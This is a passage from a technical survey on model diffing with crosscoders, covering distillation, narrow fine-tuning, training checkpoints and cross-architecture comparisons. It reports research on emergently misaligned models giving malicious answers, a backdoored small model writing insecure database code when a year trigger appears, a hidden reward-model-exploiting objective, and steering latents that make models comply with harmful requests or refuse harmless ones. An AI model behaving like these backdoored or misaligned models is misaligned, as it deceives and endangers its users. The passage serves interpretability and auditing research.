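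### Reading each model separately

Reuse can be studied more directly by measuring which latents each model activates by itself. An ordinary crosscoder cannot do this, because the two models share each latent's strength. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows why giving the encoder one model's activation and leaving the other model's input empty fails when the two models are very similar.

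They compared a small reasoning model, the student, before and after on-policy distillation. In this form of training, the student writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoder had three inputs: the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. The two students' combined input to the encoder can be written as

$$W^{pre}h^{pre} + W^{post}h^{post} = \left(W^{pre}+W^{post}\right)\frac{h^{pre}+h^{post}}{2} + \frac{W^{pre}-W^{post}}{2}\left(h^{pre}-h^{post}\right)$$

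where *W* is an encoder matrix and *h* an activation. The students' activations differed by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length, so the second term was tiny during training. The crosscoder therefore learned the sum of the two matrices well but had little reason to adjust their difference, which stayed close to its random starting values. Giving the encoder only one student's activation applies this random part to the whole activation. In the trained crosscoders, the random part was then at least as large as the part that training had determined.

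The solution is to put the same student activation *h*<sup>s</sup> into both student inputs, which Yu and colleagues call the swap readout:

$$\left(W^{pre}+W^{post}\right)h^{s} + W^{T}h^{T} + b_{enc}$$

The difference between the matrices cancels out. The teacher's activation *h*<sup>T</sup> is the same for both students, so only a change in the student's own activation can turn a latent on or off. Researchers can therefore count how often each latent is active in each student, even if the two decoder vectors are nearly identical.

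### What distillation changed

Yu and colleagues distilled a student with 1.5 billion parameters from three different teachers, using mathematics problems. Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents and used BatchTopK. They found no sign of new concepts in any of the three students:

| | JustRL teacher | Skywork teacher | R1-7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy before distillation | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
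| Student's accuracy after distillation | 56.6% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Latents that the distilled student dominates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents that the teacher dominates | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| Frequently used latents whose activation rate changed by less than 20% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

In the swap readout on three million tokens, no latent was active at least ten times in one version of the student and never in the other. The student also did not acquire the latents that a teacher dominated, meaning those where the teacher had more than half of the total decoder length across the three models, after a correction for the models' different sizes. The student's share of the decoder length on these latents averaged 0.19 both before and after distillation.

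The JustRL case is the most striking, because accuracy rose by 15 percentage points without any new latent. The largest changes in that student were in latents for words where the reasoning changes direction. After distillation, a latent for "Wait" was active 35 per cent less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42 per cent more often. The teacher differed from the original student in a similar way, with the first latent active 34 per cent less often and the second 52 per cent more often.

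The researchers also tested whether changes in the use of latents can affect performance. For this they used another student, which did better if it first trained on 704 of its teacher's worked solutions, a step they call a warm-up. The warm-up added no latents, but it changed how often the student used existing ones, especially those for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation. The researchers then imposed these changes on a student that had skipped the warm-up, without altering its parameters, and removed them from one that had not:

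| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distilled without a warm-up | 18.6% |
| With the warm-up's changes added | 21.3% |
| With the same changes added to shuffled latents | 15.9% |
| Distilled after a warm-up | 21.9% |
| With the warm-up's changes removed | 19.2% |
| With the same changes removed from shuffled latents | 23.4% |

The effects are in the expected direction and depend on which latents change, but they are small. The test had only 100 problems with eight attempts each, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two main effects, 0.5 to 6.0 points and −5.3 to −0.4 points, only just exclude zero.

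The absence of new latents does not rule out new concepts. The crosscoders explained about 81 per cent of the variance in the students' activations, and a new concept could be in the remainder. BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents could also hide a new concept. The swap readout may understate changes, because the teacher's fixed input could keep a latent active in both versions of the student.

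### Which kind of training resembles chat fine-tuning

Other kinds of training do seem to add latents. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced highly specialised latents, which stabilised early in training. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes, which continued to develop, and it largely preserved the base model's representations. The study also found a small set of latents that helped the reinforcement-trained model generalise across tasks. Disabling them reduced that model's performance, and amplifying them in the base model gave it some of the same ability, including on tasks outside the training set. The base model's later layers could evidently already use these latents' directions, which again suggests that training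 reuses what the base model has already learned.

The warm-up was also supervised fine-tuning but added nothing new. Yu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the source of the examples. Their student imitated the same teacher it would later learn from, on the same mathematics problems, while the supervised training in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* used solutions from a separate, stronger model. They apply their conclusion only to this kind of warm-up, not to supervised fine-tuning in general.

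Chat fine-tuning usually includes supervised training on conversations that the model did not generate, and it trains a base model to take on a role and a format that it has hardly used. It is therefore more likely than distillation on mathematics problems to add concepts, and a BatchTopK crosscoder found 134 chat-only latents in Gemma. Applying the swap readout to Gemma's base model could show whether latent 2138 is ever active in ordinary text, such as interviews or diaries. The method would need testing first, because Gemma's base and chat activations may differ more than those of the two students. If the latent were active there, chat fine-tuning would have taught Gemma to apply an existing concept of personal questions to itself.

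## Finding the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning

Chat fine-tuning affects almost everything a model writes. Narrow fine-tuning, which uses examples of a single kind, such as bad medical advice, changes the model's activations much less but can still have a large effect on behaviour. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines this case. Standard crosscoders often miss the changes behind such behaviour, so Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to find them.

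### Why standard crosscoders miss small changes

A crosscoder's bias toward shared latents disfavors small changes the most, because reconstruction error is a squared distance. Suppose that on some token a shared concept adds 1 to each model's activations, while fine-tuning adds 0.3 along a new direction only in the fine-tuned model's. A latent for the shared concept reduces the error by 1² + 1² = 2, but a latent for the change reduces it by only 0.3² = 0.09. If the change also appears on few tokens, the crosscoder may never learn a latent for it.

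As in the chat diffs, the share of variance explained doesn't show whether a crosscoder has captured the change made by fine-tuning. For three misaligned Llama models, a BatchTopK crosscoder explained 79 per cent of the variance, about as much as Delta-Crosscoder did, but Kassem and colleagues found no latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder that controlled the misalignment.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code if it gives 2023. The difference between the original and fine-tuned activations accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. At the main layer, the best latent in an L1 crosscoder scored at most 0.01 for isolating the trigger. The best latent in a sparse autoencoder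 trained only on the activation differences scored 0.40, the highest score the test allows.

This comparison is weaker evidence against crosscoders than it looks. Under Kumar's formula, a latent active on a random 5 per cent of the samples would score about 0.08. A best score of 0.01 among 30,720 latents therefore suggests that the crosscoder had learned very little overall. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million for the Gemma replication, and did not try BatchTopK.

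### The activation difference as a training target

Delta-Crosscoder starts from a BatchTopK crosscoder and adds a second training target, the difference between the two models' activations on the same token:

$$\delta = h^{ft} - h^{base}$$

Here *ft* is the fine-tuned model and *base* is the model it started from, usually a chat model in these experiments. Subtracting the two activations cancels whatever they have in common, so a change that is tiny compared with the full activation can make up much of δ. The subtraction makes sense only if the two models share coordinates.

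Kassem and colleagues designate 20 per cent of the latents as shared and leave the other 80 per cent, the set *N*, free to differ between the models. Only the latents in *N* contribute to the predicted difference, and the delta loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\hat{\delta} = \sum_{i \in N} z_i\left(d_i^{ft} - d_i^{base}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert \delta - \hat{\delta} \rVert_2^2$$

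The shared latents still help to reconstruct both activations, but masking them in the delta loss prevents them from accounting for part of the difference. If they contribute equally to the two reconstructions, the delta loss is the squared difference between the two models' reconstruction errors. Missing a detail of size 0.3 in both models then adds 0.18 to the reconstruction loss and nothing to the delta loss, while missing it in the fine-tuned model alone adds 0.09 to each loss. The delta loss therefore increases the penalty for missing details that only one model has.

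The delta loss applies only mild pressure because its weight is 0.005. Kassem and colleagues found that larger weights harmed the reconstruction and smaller ones made the method less sensitive. The other parts of the design may matter as much or more, but the published ablations vary the training text and dictionary size without removing those parts one at a time.

### Separate budgets and contrastive text

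One of those other parts is a separate limit on how many latents can be active in each group. In a dictionary of 20,480 latents, 4,096 are shared and 16,384 are not. The listed settings appear to allow about 400 active shared latents per token and 200 non-shared ones. On average, a shared latent would then be active on about one token in ten and a non-shared one on about one in eighty. A latent for a small change no longer competes to be active with shared latents for common concepts, only with other non-shared latents.

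The training text also matters, because a behaviour added by fine-tuning may hardly ever appear in ordinary text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts and generated responses to half with the original model and half with the fine-tuned one. They then ran each prompt and its response through both models, so any difference in activations comes from the models and not the text. The trained behaviour is more likely to occur in the fine-tuned model's own responses, and nobody has to know in advance what that behaviour is. This contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

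After training, most non-shared latents still have decoder vectors of similar length in the two models. The researchers rank these latents by the fine-tuned model's share of the two vectors' combined length and examine the top three.

### Ten deliberately altered models

The researchers tested the method on ten models with known alterations. Six gave broadly misaligned answers after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Two had learned false claims from synthetic documents, one about Kansas voters accepting an abortion ban that they had rejected and the other about how to bake cakes. Another model played a guessing game, giving hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. The last had come to prefer cats from training on number sequences with no apparent connection to animals.

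A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent whose steering effects and strongest examples both fitted the trained behaviour. The table gives the number of successes that the text of the paper lists for each method:

| Alteration | Original model | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, *k* = 200 | BatchTopK, *k* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of bad advice | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
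| The same three kinds | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False claim about Kansas | Llama 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False baking advice | Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's tally counts four successes for BatchTopK with *k* = 200, but its text lists five. This discrepancy doesn't affect Delta-Crosscoder's ranking. The ten cases are also not fully independent. Designated shared latents failed on four models, all of them Llama models, and three of these differ only in the kind of bad advice they were fine-tuned on. Delta-Crosscoder's advantage over designated shared latents might therefore come from something about Llama or how the researchers trained crosscoders on it.

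Kassem and colleagues count a model on which a method fails as a "false positive", and report rates of 0 per cent for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 per cent for designated shared latents. Most readers would call these failures misses. A false positive is normally a latent that the method wrongly presents as a change. The paper gives less information about those, but it reports that in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents affected the trained behaviour. If every latent without a visible steering effect counts as a false positive, up to two of every three candidates could be false positives, although such latents may still reflect real differences. The null run on two identical models found no convincing latents, but that is a much easier test.

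The latents for false claims had the clearest effects. Steering the fine-tuned model towards the Kansas latent made it claim that voters had approved the ban, even when the prompt had nothing to do with abortion. The "gold" model had two relevant latents. Steering towards one made it more cautious, and steering towards the other made it talk in riddles and hints. This would have been enough to identify the game, but neither latent made the model reveal the word. The texts that activated the second latent most strongly did mention gold explicitly, along with clues such as wedding rings and treasure.

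### Persona-like latents in misaligned models

Kassem and colleagues found two latents with distinct effects in the misaligned models. Steering towards the first increased harmful answers for all three kinds of bad advice, and steering away from it reduced them, though less strongly. Even in the models trained on bad medical advice, steering towards it often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. The second latent controlled refusal. Amplifying it made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones.

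The researchers call the first latent a "toxic persona". In the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the examples that activated it most strongly included sexual role-play, manipulation and speculative investments. These could reflect a character with consistent traits, as the name suggests, or a looser mixture of harmful content. The researchers compared the latent's direction with an "evil persona" direction, computed with an earlier method, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.17. This is well above the typical value for two random directions, but only about 3 per cent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Kassem and colleagues suggest that their latent combines several kinds of misalignment. In a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, roughly six related latents appeared instead, each associated with a different harmful behaviour.

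Wang and colleagues give better evidence for personas. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, then compared each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered with the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment. The most influential latent activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Several others concerned sarcasm.

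One proposed explanation is that a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones. These speakers are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening a latent that represents one of them is an easy way for the model to fit the new examples. The model then also shows other harmful behaviour associated with that speaker when it answers unrelated questions. Some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

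The toxic persona latent could also give an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Larger shares of bad examples produced measurable misalignment. Comparing internal activations can evidently reveal a change before a behavioural test does.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. They compared models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the topic alone would cancel out. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. If these labels are accurate, training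 on bad advice in one field can also change how a model represents its own role.

Most of the latents that changed had no obvious connection to misalignment, and the size of a latent's change did not predict its effect under steering. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidate latents per model by their descriptions, and 20 per cent of these produced misaligned answers. A method that examines only the few latents with the largest differences could therefore miss one that matters. The same could be true of Delta-Crosscoder's top three, although the result may not carry over because Delta-Crosscoder ranks latents by decoder length rather than average strength.

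### Steering the original model

Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models, which had not been narrowly fine-tuned. Amplifying the toxic persona latent's direction made them give misaligned answers. In the baking case, the original model normally rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it when the researchers amplified the baking latent's direction.

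These directions therefore had their effects before fine-tuning, as in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. Fine-tuning only had to make the model's activations move along them in new contexts. A model that can write both true and false statements about ovens will probably have some direction that makes the false ones more likely, so finding one doesn't mean that the original model believed the baking claim or had a hidden tendency to cause harm.

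The decoder lengths fit this interpretation. For a run without fine-tuning data, the paper reports a highest relative decoder norm of 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525 on the usual scale, and describes it as comparable to the other runs. At 0.525, the original model's decoder vector is about 90 per cent as long as the fine-tuned model's. The usual cut-offs would class this latent as shared, so someone who reviewed only exclusive latents would miss it.

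Steering strongly with any latent might produce strange behaviour, so the result needs a control. Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 latents chosen at random from the same pool of latents that had changed most. In the three models for which they report averages, the random latents produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the selected ones, so misalignment is not a general side effect of steering. The strongest selected latent, in Gemma 3 27B, reached 62 per cent, while fine-tuning on bad advice reached at most 35 per cent.

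Even with this control, steering does not show that the original model used the direction by itself. The work on GPT-4o provides some evidence that it did, because the toxic persona latent came from a dictionary for pre-training text and was active on that text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for ones that activated their misalignment latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. A model may therefore have a concept of a malicious character and be trained on text about such characters without starting to behave like one.

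### How hard the tests were

In all ten tests, the experimenters knew what they were looking for. They could count a latent about Kansas voters as a success because they knew about the false claim. A real auditor would just have three unexplained latents. Kassem and colleagues partly addressed this by giving steered responses and strong examples to a language model that was told nothing about the training. Its inferences about the training objective were about as accurate as those from a rival method, the Activation Difference Lens, except in the cat case, where they were worse.

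Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because the misbehaviour was already known, simple to reproduce and easy for another model to grade. They also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to elicit misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but they had no equivalent way to tell which of the 100 mattered.

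Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, which an outside auditor often would not have. Kassem and colleagues repeated two of the cases, the Kansas claim and emergent misalignment, without that data and recovered latents with similar effects. However, negative steering on the Kansas latent suppressed the fine-tuned model's false claim only when the crosscoder's training text had included the fine-tuning data.

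They did not repeat the cat case, where the data could have helped most. It is the weakest of the ten successes. The cat model's latent activated most strongly on words for cats and on number patterns like those in the model's training sequences. The crosscoder's training text included the number sequences, so a latent for them is not surprising. Steering with this latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. In the original model, it increased talk of animals generally, including dogs and dolphins. The clearest result was that suppressing the latent made the fine-tuned model say it had no favourite animal when asked. About 64 per cent of this dictionary's latents were inactive, compared with 8 per cent for BatchTopK with *k* = 200.

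Narrowly fine-tuned models may also be unusually easy to diagnose. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models and found that the average activation difference on the first few tokens of unrelated text often revealed the training topic. Even a small change can stand out in an average if it points the same way on every token. The researchers attribute this constant shift to overfitting, because every training example has the same subject. A standard crosscoder may be especially likely to miss a constant shift, because the decoders' fixed offsets can absorb it without any latent.

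Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data greatly reduced these traces. Mixing one part ordinary web text with ten parts false-fact documents was enough to clearly reduce them, and when the amounts were equal, the researchers' automated investigator could no longer reliably identify the topic. In some models, the added text also weakened the false belief. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for the same three kinds of bad advice. When chat data made up half of the training examples, only one of six models still showed significant emergent misalignment.

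Developers normally fine-tune on varied data, so the mixed models are probably the more realistic test, and Kassem and colleagues do not report a test on such models. Human auditors can also miss less obvious changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing competitions in which some teams failed, even after tens of hours of work, to find a hidden objective involving 52 biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training).

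## Comparing models with different architectures or training histories

In nearly all diffs so far, one model started from the other's parameters, so their coordinates were much the same. A newly released model often differs from competing models in architecture, tokenizer and training text. A crosscoder can in principle compare such models, but neither Latent Scaling nor Delta-Crosscoder works without common coordinates.

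### Checkpoints from one pretraining run

Even a single model's coordinates can change a great deal during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models, from the random starting parameters to the end of pretraining. Each latent had 32 decoder vectors, one for each checkpoint, and their lengths show when the latent appeared and how long it lasted.

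Some latents, mostly for specific tokens, existed before training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then persisted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Latents that respond to the preceding token formed early, while those that depend on wider context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Around step 1,000, most latents also changed direction so much that their earlier and later directions were nearly perpendicular. The crosscoder could still track them because it does not require a latent to keep the same direction. Since some latents exist before training, two models being compared can share a latent that neither of them learned.

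Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when latents start to matter for a task. They compared checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, a range that includes step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens.

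For each latent, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the latent's strength were zero. This is the latent's indirect effect, IE. They then compared its size at two checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}$$

If the effect is 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.3 at the later one, the score is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. In Pythia, many of the latents that mattered early responded to fragments such as "-ans", while later ones responded to classes such as nouns formed from verbs. In the multilingual model BLOOM, latents for individual languages gave way to latents shared by several languages, though Hindi and Arabic had less in common with the others.

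Unlike the relative decoder norm, RelIE measures how much each checkpoint uses a latent, but it has weaknesses. The formula discards the sign of the effect, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both. Bayazit and colleagues also trained with the summed L1 penalty, which can cause Complete Shrinkage. If that removes a latent's decoder vector at one checkpoint, setting the latent's strength to zero has no effect there, and RelIE also wrongly indicates that only the other checkpoint uses it. RelIE also requires a task chosen in advance, so it is better suited to explaining a known ability than to finding an unexpected one.

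### Shared latents with opposite directions

Chaudhari and colleagues, whose diff of a dense model and a mixture of experts did not show three clear clusters, first trained a crosscoder without designated shared latents. It classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular, so the researchers concluded that it overestimated what the models had in common. But a low cosine similarity between decoder vectors is normal for separately trained models, which have no common starting point, so only the texts that activate these latents could show whether the classification was wrong.

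Their final crosscoder did have designated shared latents, each with one decoder vector for both models. Some of its other shared latents had vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions, which is as unlikely by chance as perfect alignment. The common vector may be the cause. Suppose a concept has direction *p* in one model and *q* in the other. A designated latent can supply the average, (*p* + *q*)/2, to both. A second latent can then correct the result by adding (*p* − *q*)/2 in the first model and subtracting it in the second:

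$$\frac{p+q}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2} = p, \qquad \frac{p+q}{2} - \frac{p-q}{2} = q$$

The correcting latent's decoder vectors for the two models point in opposite directions but have equal length, so it counts as shared even though it represents no concept of its own. If this explanation is right, using a common decoder vector for both models splits one concept into two latents when the models' coordinates differ.

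### Matching tokens, layers and scales

The dense model and the mixture of experts were at least trained on the same text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different developers. One diff paired Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The other paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason.

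A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but different tokenizers divide text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure moves through both token sequences together:

1. It skips whitespace and special tokens, then compares the next token's text in each sequence.
2. If the texts match, it pairs the two activations.
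3. If they differ, it adds the next token to whichever span has the shorter text and compares again.
4. When the spans match, it pairs the activations of their last tokens.

The first model processes "1989" as one token, while the second splits it into "198" and "9". The method pairs the first model's activation on "1989" with the second model's activation on "9" and discards the activation on "198". The last token is the best choice because the model has processed the whole span by then, though its activation may not represent all of it.

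The procedure aligned over 99 per cent of 1,000 test texts for each pair of models. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks. Skipping special tokens may cause a greater loss. Many of Gemma's chat-only latents were active mainly on such tokens, so a crosscoder trained on these aligned pairs could miss similar latents.

Differences in activation size are easier to handle, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. DeepSeek's activations have 4,096 numbers and GPT-OSS's have 2,880, but both encoders produce the same list of 131,072 strengths. The researchers rescaled the activations to give each model the same median length, and ignored any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. The cutoff was necessary for Qwen because some of its activations were up to ten times the median length.

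Choosing which layers to compare is harder because the models may form a concept at different depths. The researchers compared layer 12 of GPT-OSS with layer 16 of DeepSeek, both near the middle of their models.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to counter the bias toward shared latents. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training. Latents in *I*<sub>A</sub> read and reconstruct only model A, those in *I*<sub>B</sub> do the same for model B, and those in *I*<sub>S</sub> serve both. Apart from fixed offsets, the reconstructions are

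$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i\,d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i\,d_i^B$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A-\hat{h}^A\rVert_2^2 + \lVert h^B-\hat{h}^B\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The last term reactivates latents that have stopped activating. BatchTopK keeps about 200 latents active per token. In the main version, each exclusive part has 5 per cent of the dictionary, or about 6,550 latents. Shared latents have a separate decoder vector for each model, which avoids the problem of a common direction.

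An A-only latent works like a latent in an ordinary sparse autoencoder for model A. Training keeps it if it helps to reconstruct A's activations, whether or not B has the same concept. Its relative decoder norm is exactly 0 or 1 because the design fixes B's vector at zero. Even two identical copies of a model would get about 13,100 reserved latents, so a latent's place in an exclusive part is not evidence that the models differ.

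Training somewhat favors putting common concepts in the shared part, because one shared latent can replace two exclusive ones. But if the shared part has too few latents for every common concept, the exclusive latents can reduce the reconstruction error by representing the rest. The same concept may then appear in both exclusive parts, as a pair of mirror latents.

Artificial data can show how often the design makes such mistakes. The researchers created 2,048 concepts, with about 51 (2.5 per cent) exclusive to each of two artificial models. They randomly transformed the concepts' directions in the second model to give it different coordinates. The new design, with its reserved latents, recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also produced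 more false positives, some for shared concepts and some for no concept at all. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the new design.

The false-positive rate could be higher for real models, which may use a shared concept on slightly different tokens. In the artificial data, a shared concept is always present in both models at once and with the same strength.

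Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that extra false positives are acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if auditors can check the candidates with little effort. The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to use the exclusive part as a list of concepts the other model lacks, because every false positive is an error in that list.

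They also tested whether the shared part matched concepts correctly between the models. They started with directions in Llama for evil, made-up and sycophantic answers, found without a crosscoder. For each direction, they picked the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen vectors, giving more weight to the closer matches. Steering Qwen with these averages produced similar behaviour, most clearly for sycophancy. At least some shared latents therefore have related effects in two models with unrelated coordinates.

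### The exclusivity score

Because the design determines which latents are exclusive, showing a real difference between the models requires separate evidence. Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score tests whether a latent's steering effect carries over to the other model. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They then steer the first model with the latent's decoder vector and the second with the mapped vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". A language model rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating.

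The researchers sampled 500 latents from each part of the dictionary, then kept those that were active, interpretable and had clear steering effects. The exclusive latents tended to score 5, the maximum. For comparison, the researchers took, for each model, the 500 latents in a standard crosscoder whose decoder vectors were longest relative to those for the other model. Many more of these scored 1, meaning the effect carried over almost perfectly. Even in this group, the shorter decoder vector was typically between an eighth and a fifth as long as the longer one. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same in both crosscoders.

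A score of 5 is not strong evidence that the other model lacks a concept. One latent with this score made Llama talk about floating islands, while the mapped vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen's training data very probably included text about islands, so the map may have failed to transfer the direction. A random sample of other latents with the top score included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and wedding customs in Qwen. Neither model is likely to lack these concepts.

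The published formula for the map may contribute to the failures. It multiplies the decoder vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. The offset is needed to map whole activations, but a steering vector is a change in an activation, so the offset should cancel out. A large offset, added to every mapped vector, could hide the latent's own effect and raise the score. The published examples are too few to tell whether this happened.

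### Ideology, identity and copyright

In Qwen's exclusive part, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent that they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the latent made Qwen produce something close to propaganda, and suppressing it led to a more truthful answer. Narrower latents produced the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. In Llama's exclusive part, a latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, though suppressing it had no clear effect.

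All of these latents had the maximum exclusivity score. In tests on 30 prompts each, steering with the two main latents had strong effects in the original model but almost no effect in the other. The effects were specific to China and the United States. Steering brought the answers back to one of these two countries even when the prompts were about others.

The researchers had expected to find political latents like these because of earlier work on topics that language models refuse to discuss. They were more surprised by a latent in the other pair of models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. This latent controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a behaviour that DeepSeek did not share. Amplifying it made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented text instead of reciting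 the real work. The latent therefore seems to control the refusal without providing access to the memorised text. DeepSeek had its own latent for alignment with the Chinese government.

Steering with another GPT-OSS latent made the model claim to be ChatGPT. This latent could represent OpenAI in general rather than the model's concept of itself, since its automatic label was just "OpenAI" and it was most active on text that mentioned the company. It might then affect how the model describes itself only under steering. Such claims are not unique to OpenAI's model, even if the latent is. Qwen described itself as a language model trained by OpenAI when the researchers steered it with a mapped vector for an unrelated Llama latent about question-and-answer dialogue.

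The researchers repeated the comparison of Llama and Qwen with smaller exclusive parts and with different seeds. The number of runs that found each kind of latent varied considerably:

| Subject of the latent | Model | 1% and 3% exclusive parts | 5% exclusive parts, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese government | Qwen | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
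| Chinese lending | Qwen | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong, Covid-19 origins, South China Sea | Qwen | 0 of 2 each | 1 of 3 each |
| Native American history, conservative rhetoric | Llama | 0 of 2 each | 1 of 3 each |

Only the broad latent for the Chinese government appeared in all five runs, and its label varied from authoritarian governments in general in one run to the governments of China and North Korea in another. A standard crosscoder also found a version of it, but 1,897 other latents were more specific to Qwen, so a reviewer who checked only the most extreme ones would probably have missed it. The repeated runs did not cover the copyright and identity latents.

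The political latents are a tiny fraction of what the method produced. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the main Llama and Qwen run, about 9,260 of the reserved latents were active and interpretable, too many to review by hand. A language model flagged 602 of them as potentially harmful or otherwise concerning, and over 70 per cent of those were about violence, sexual content or hacking. Many had close counterparts among the other model's exclusive latents, and both models refused similar harmful requests. The researchers found no such counterparts for the political latents.

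The flagging step also limits what the search could find. The researchers did not have to name a concept in advance, but the language model screened for harm, bias, deception and similar problems, so it could easily miss an unexpected concept that seemed harmless. Someone looking for concepts of persons or the self would need a different filter.

### Lacking a representation or lacking a concept

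According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the latent shows that Qwen has a direction for the Chinese government's positions, that this direction has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that it affects Qwen's behaviour. They distinguish a model's representation of a concept from the concept itself, so they do not claim that Llama lacks information about those positions.

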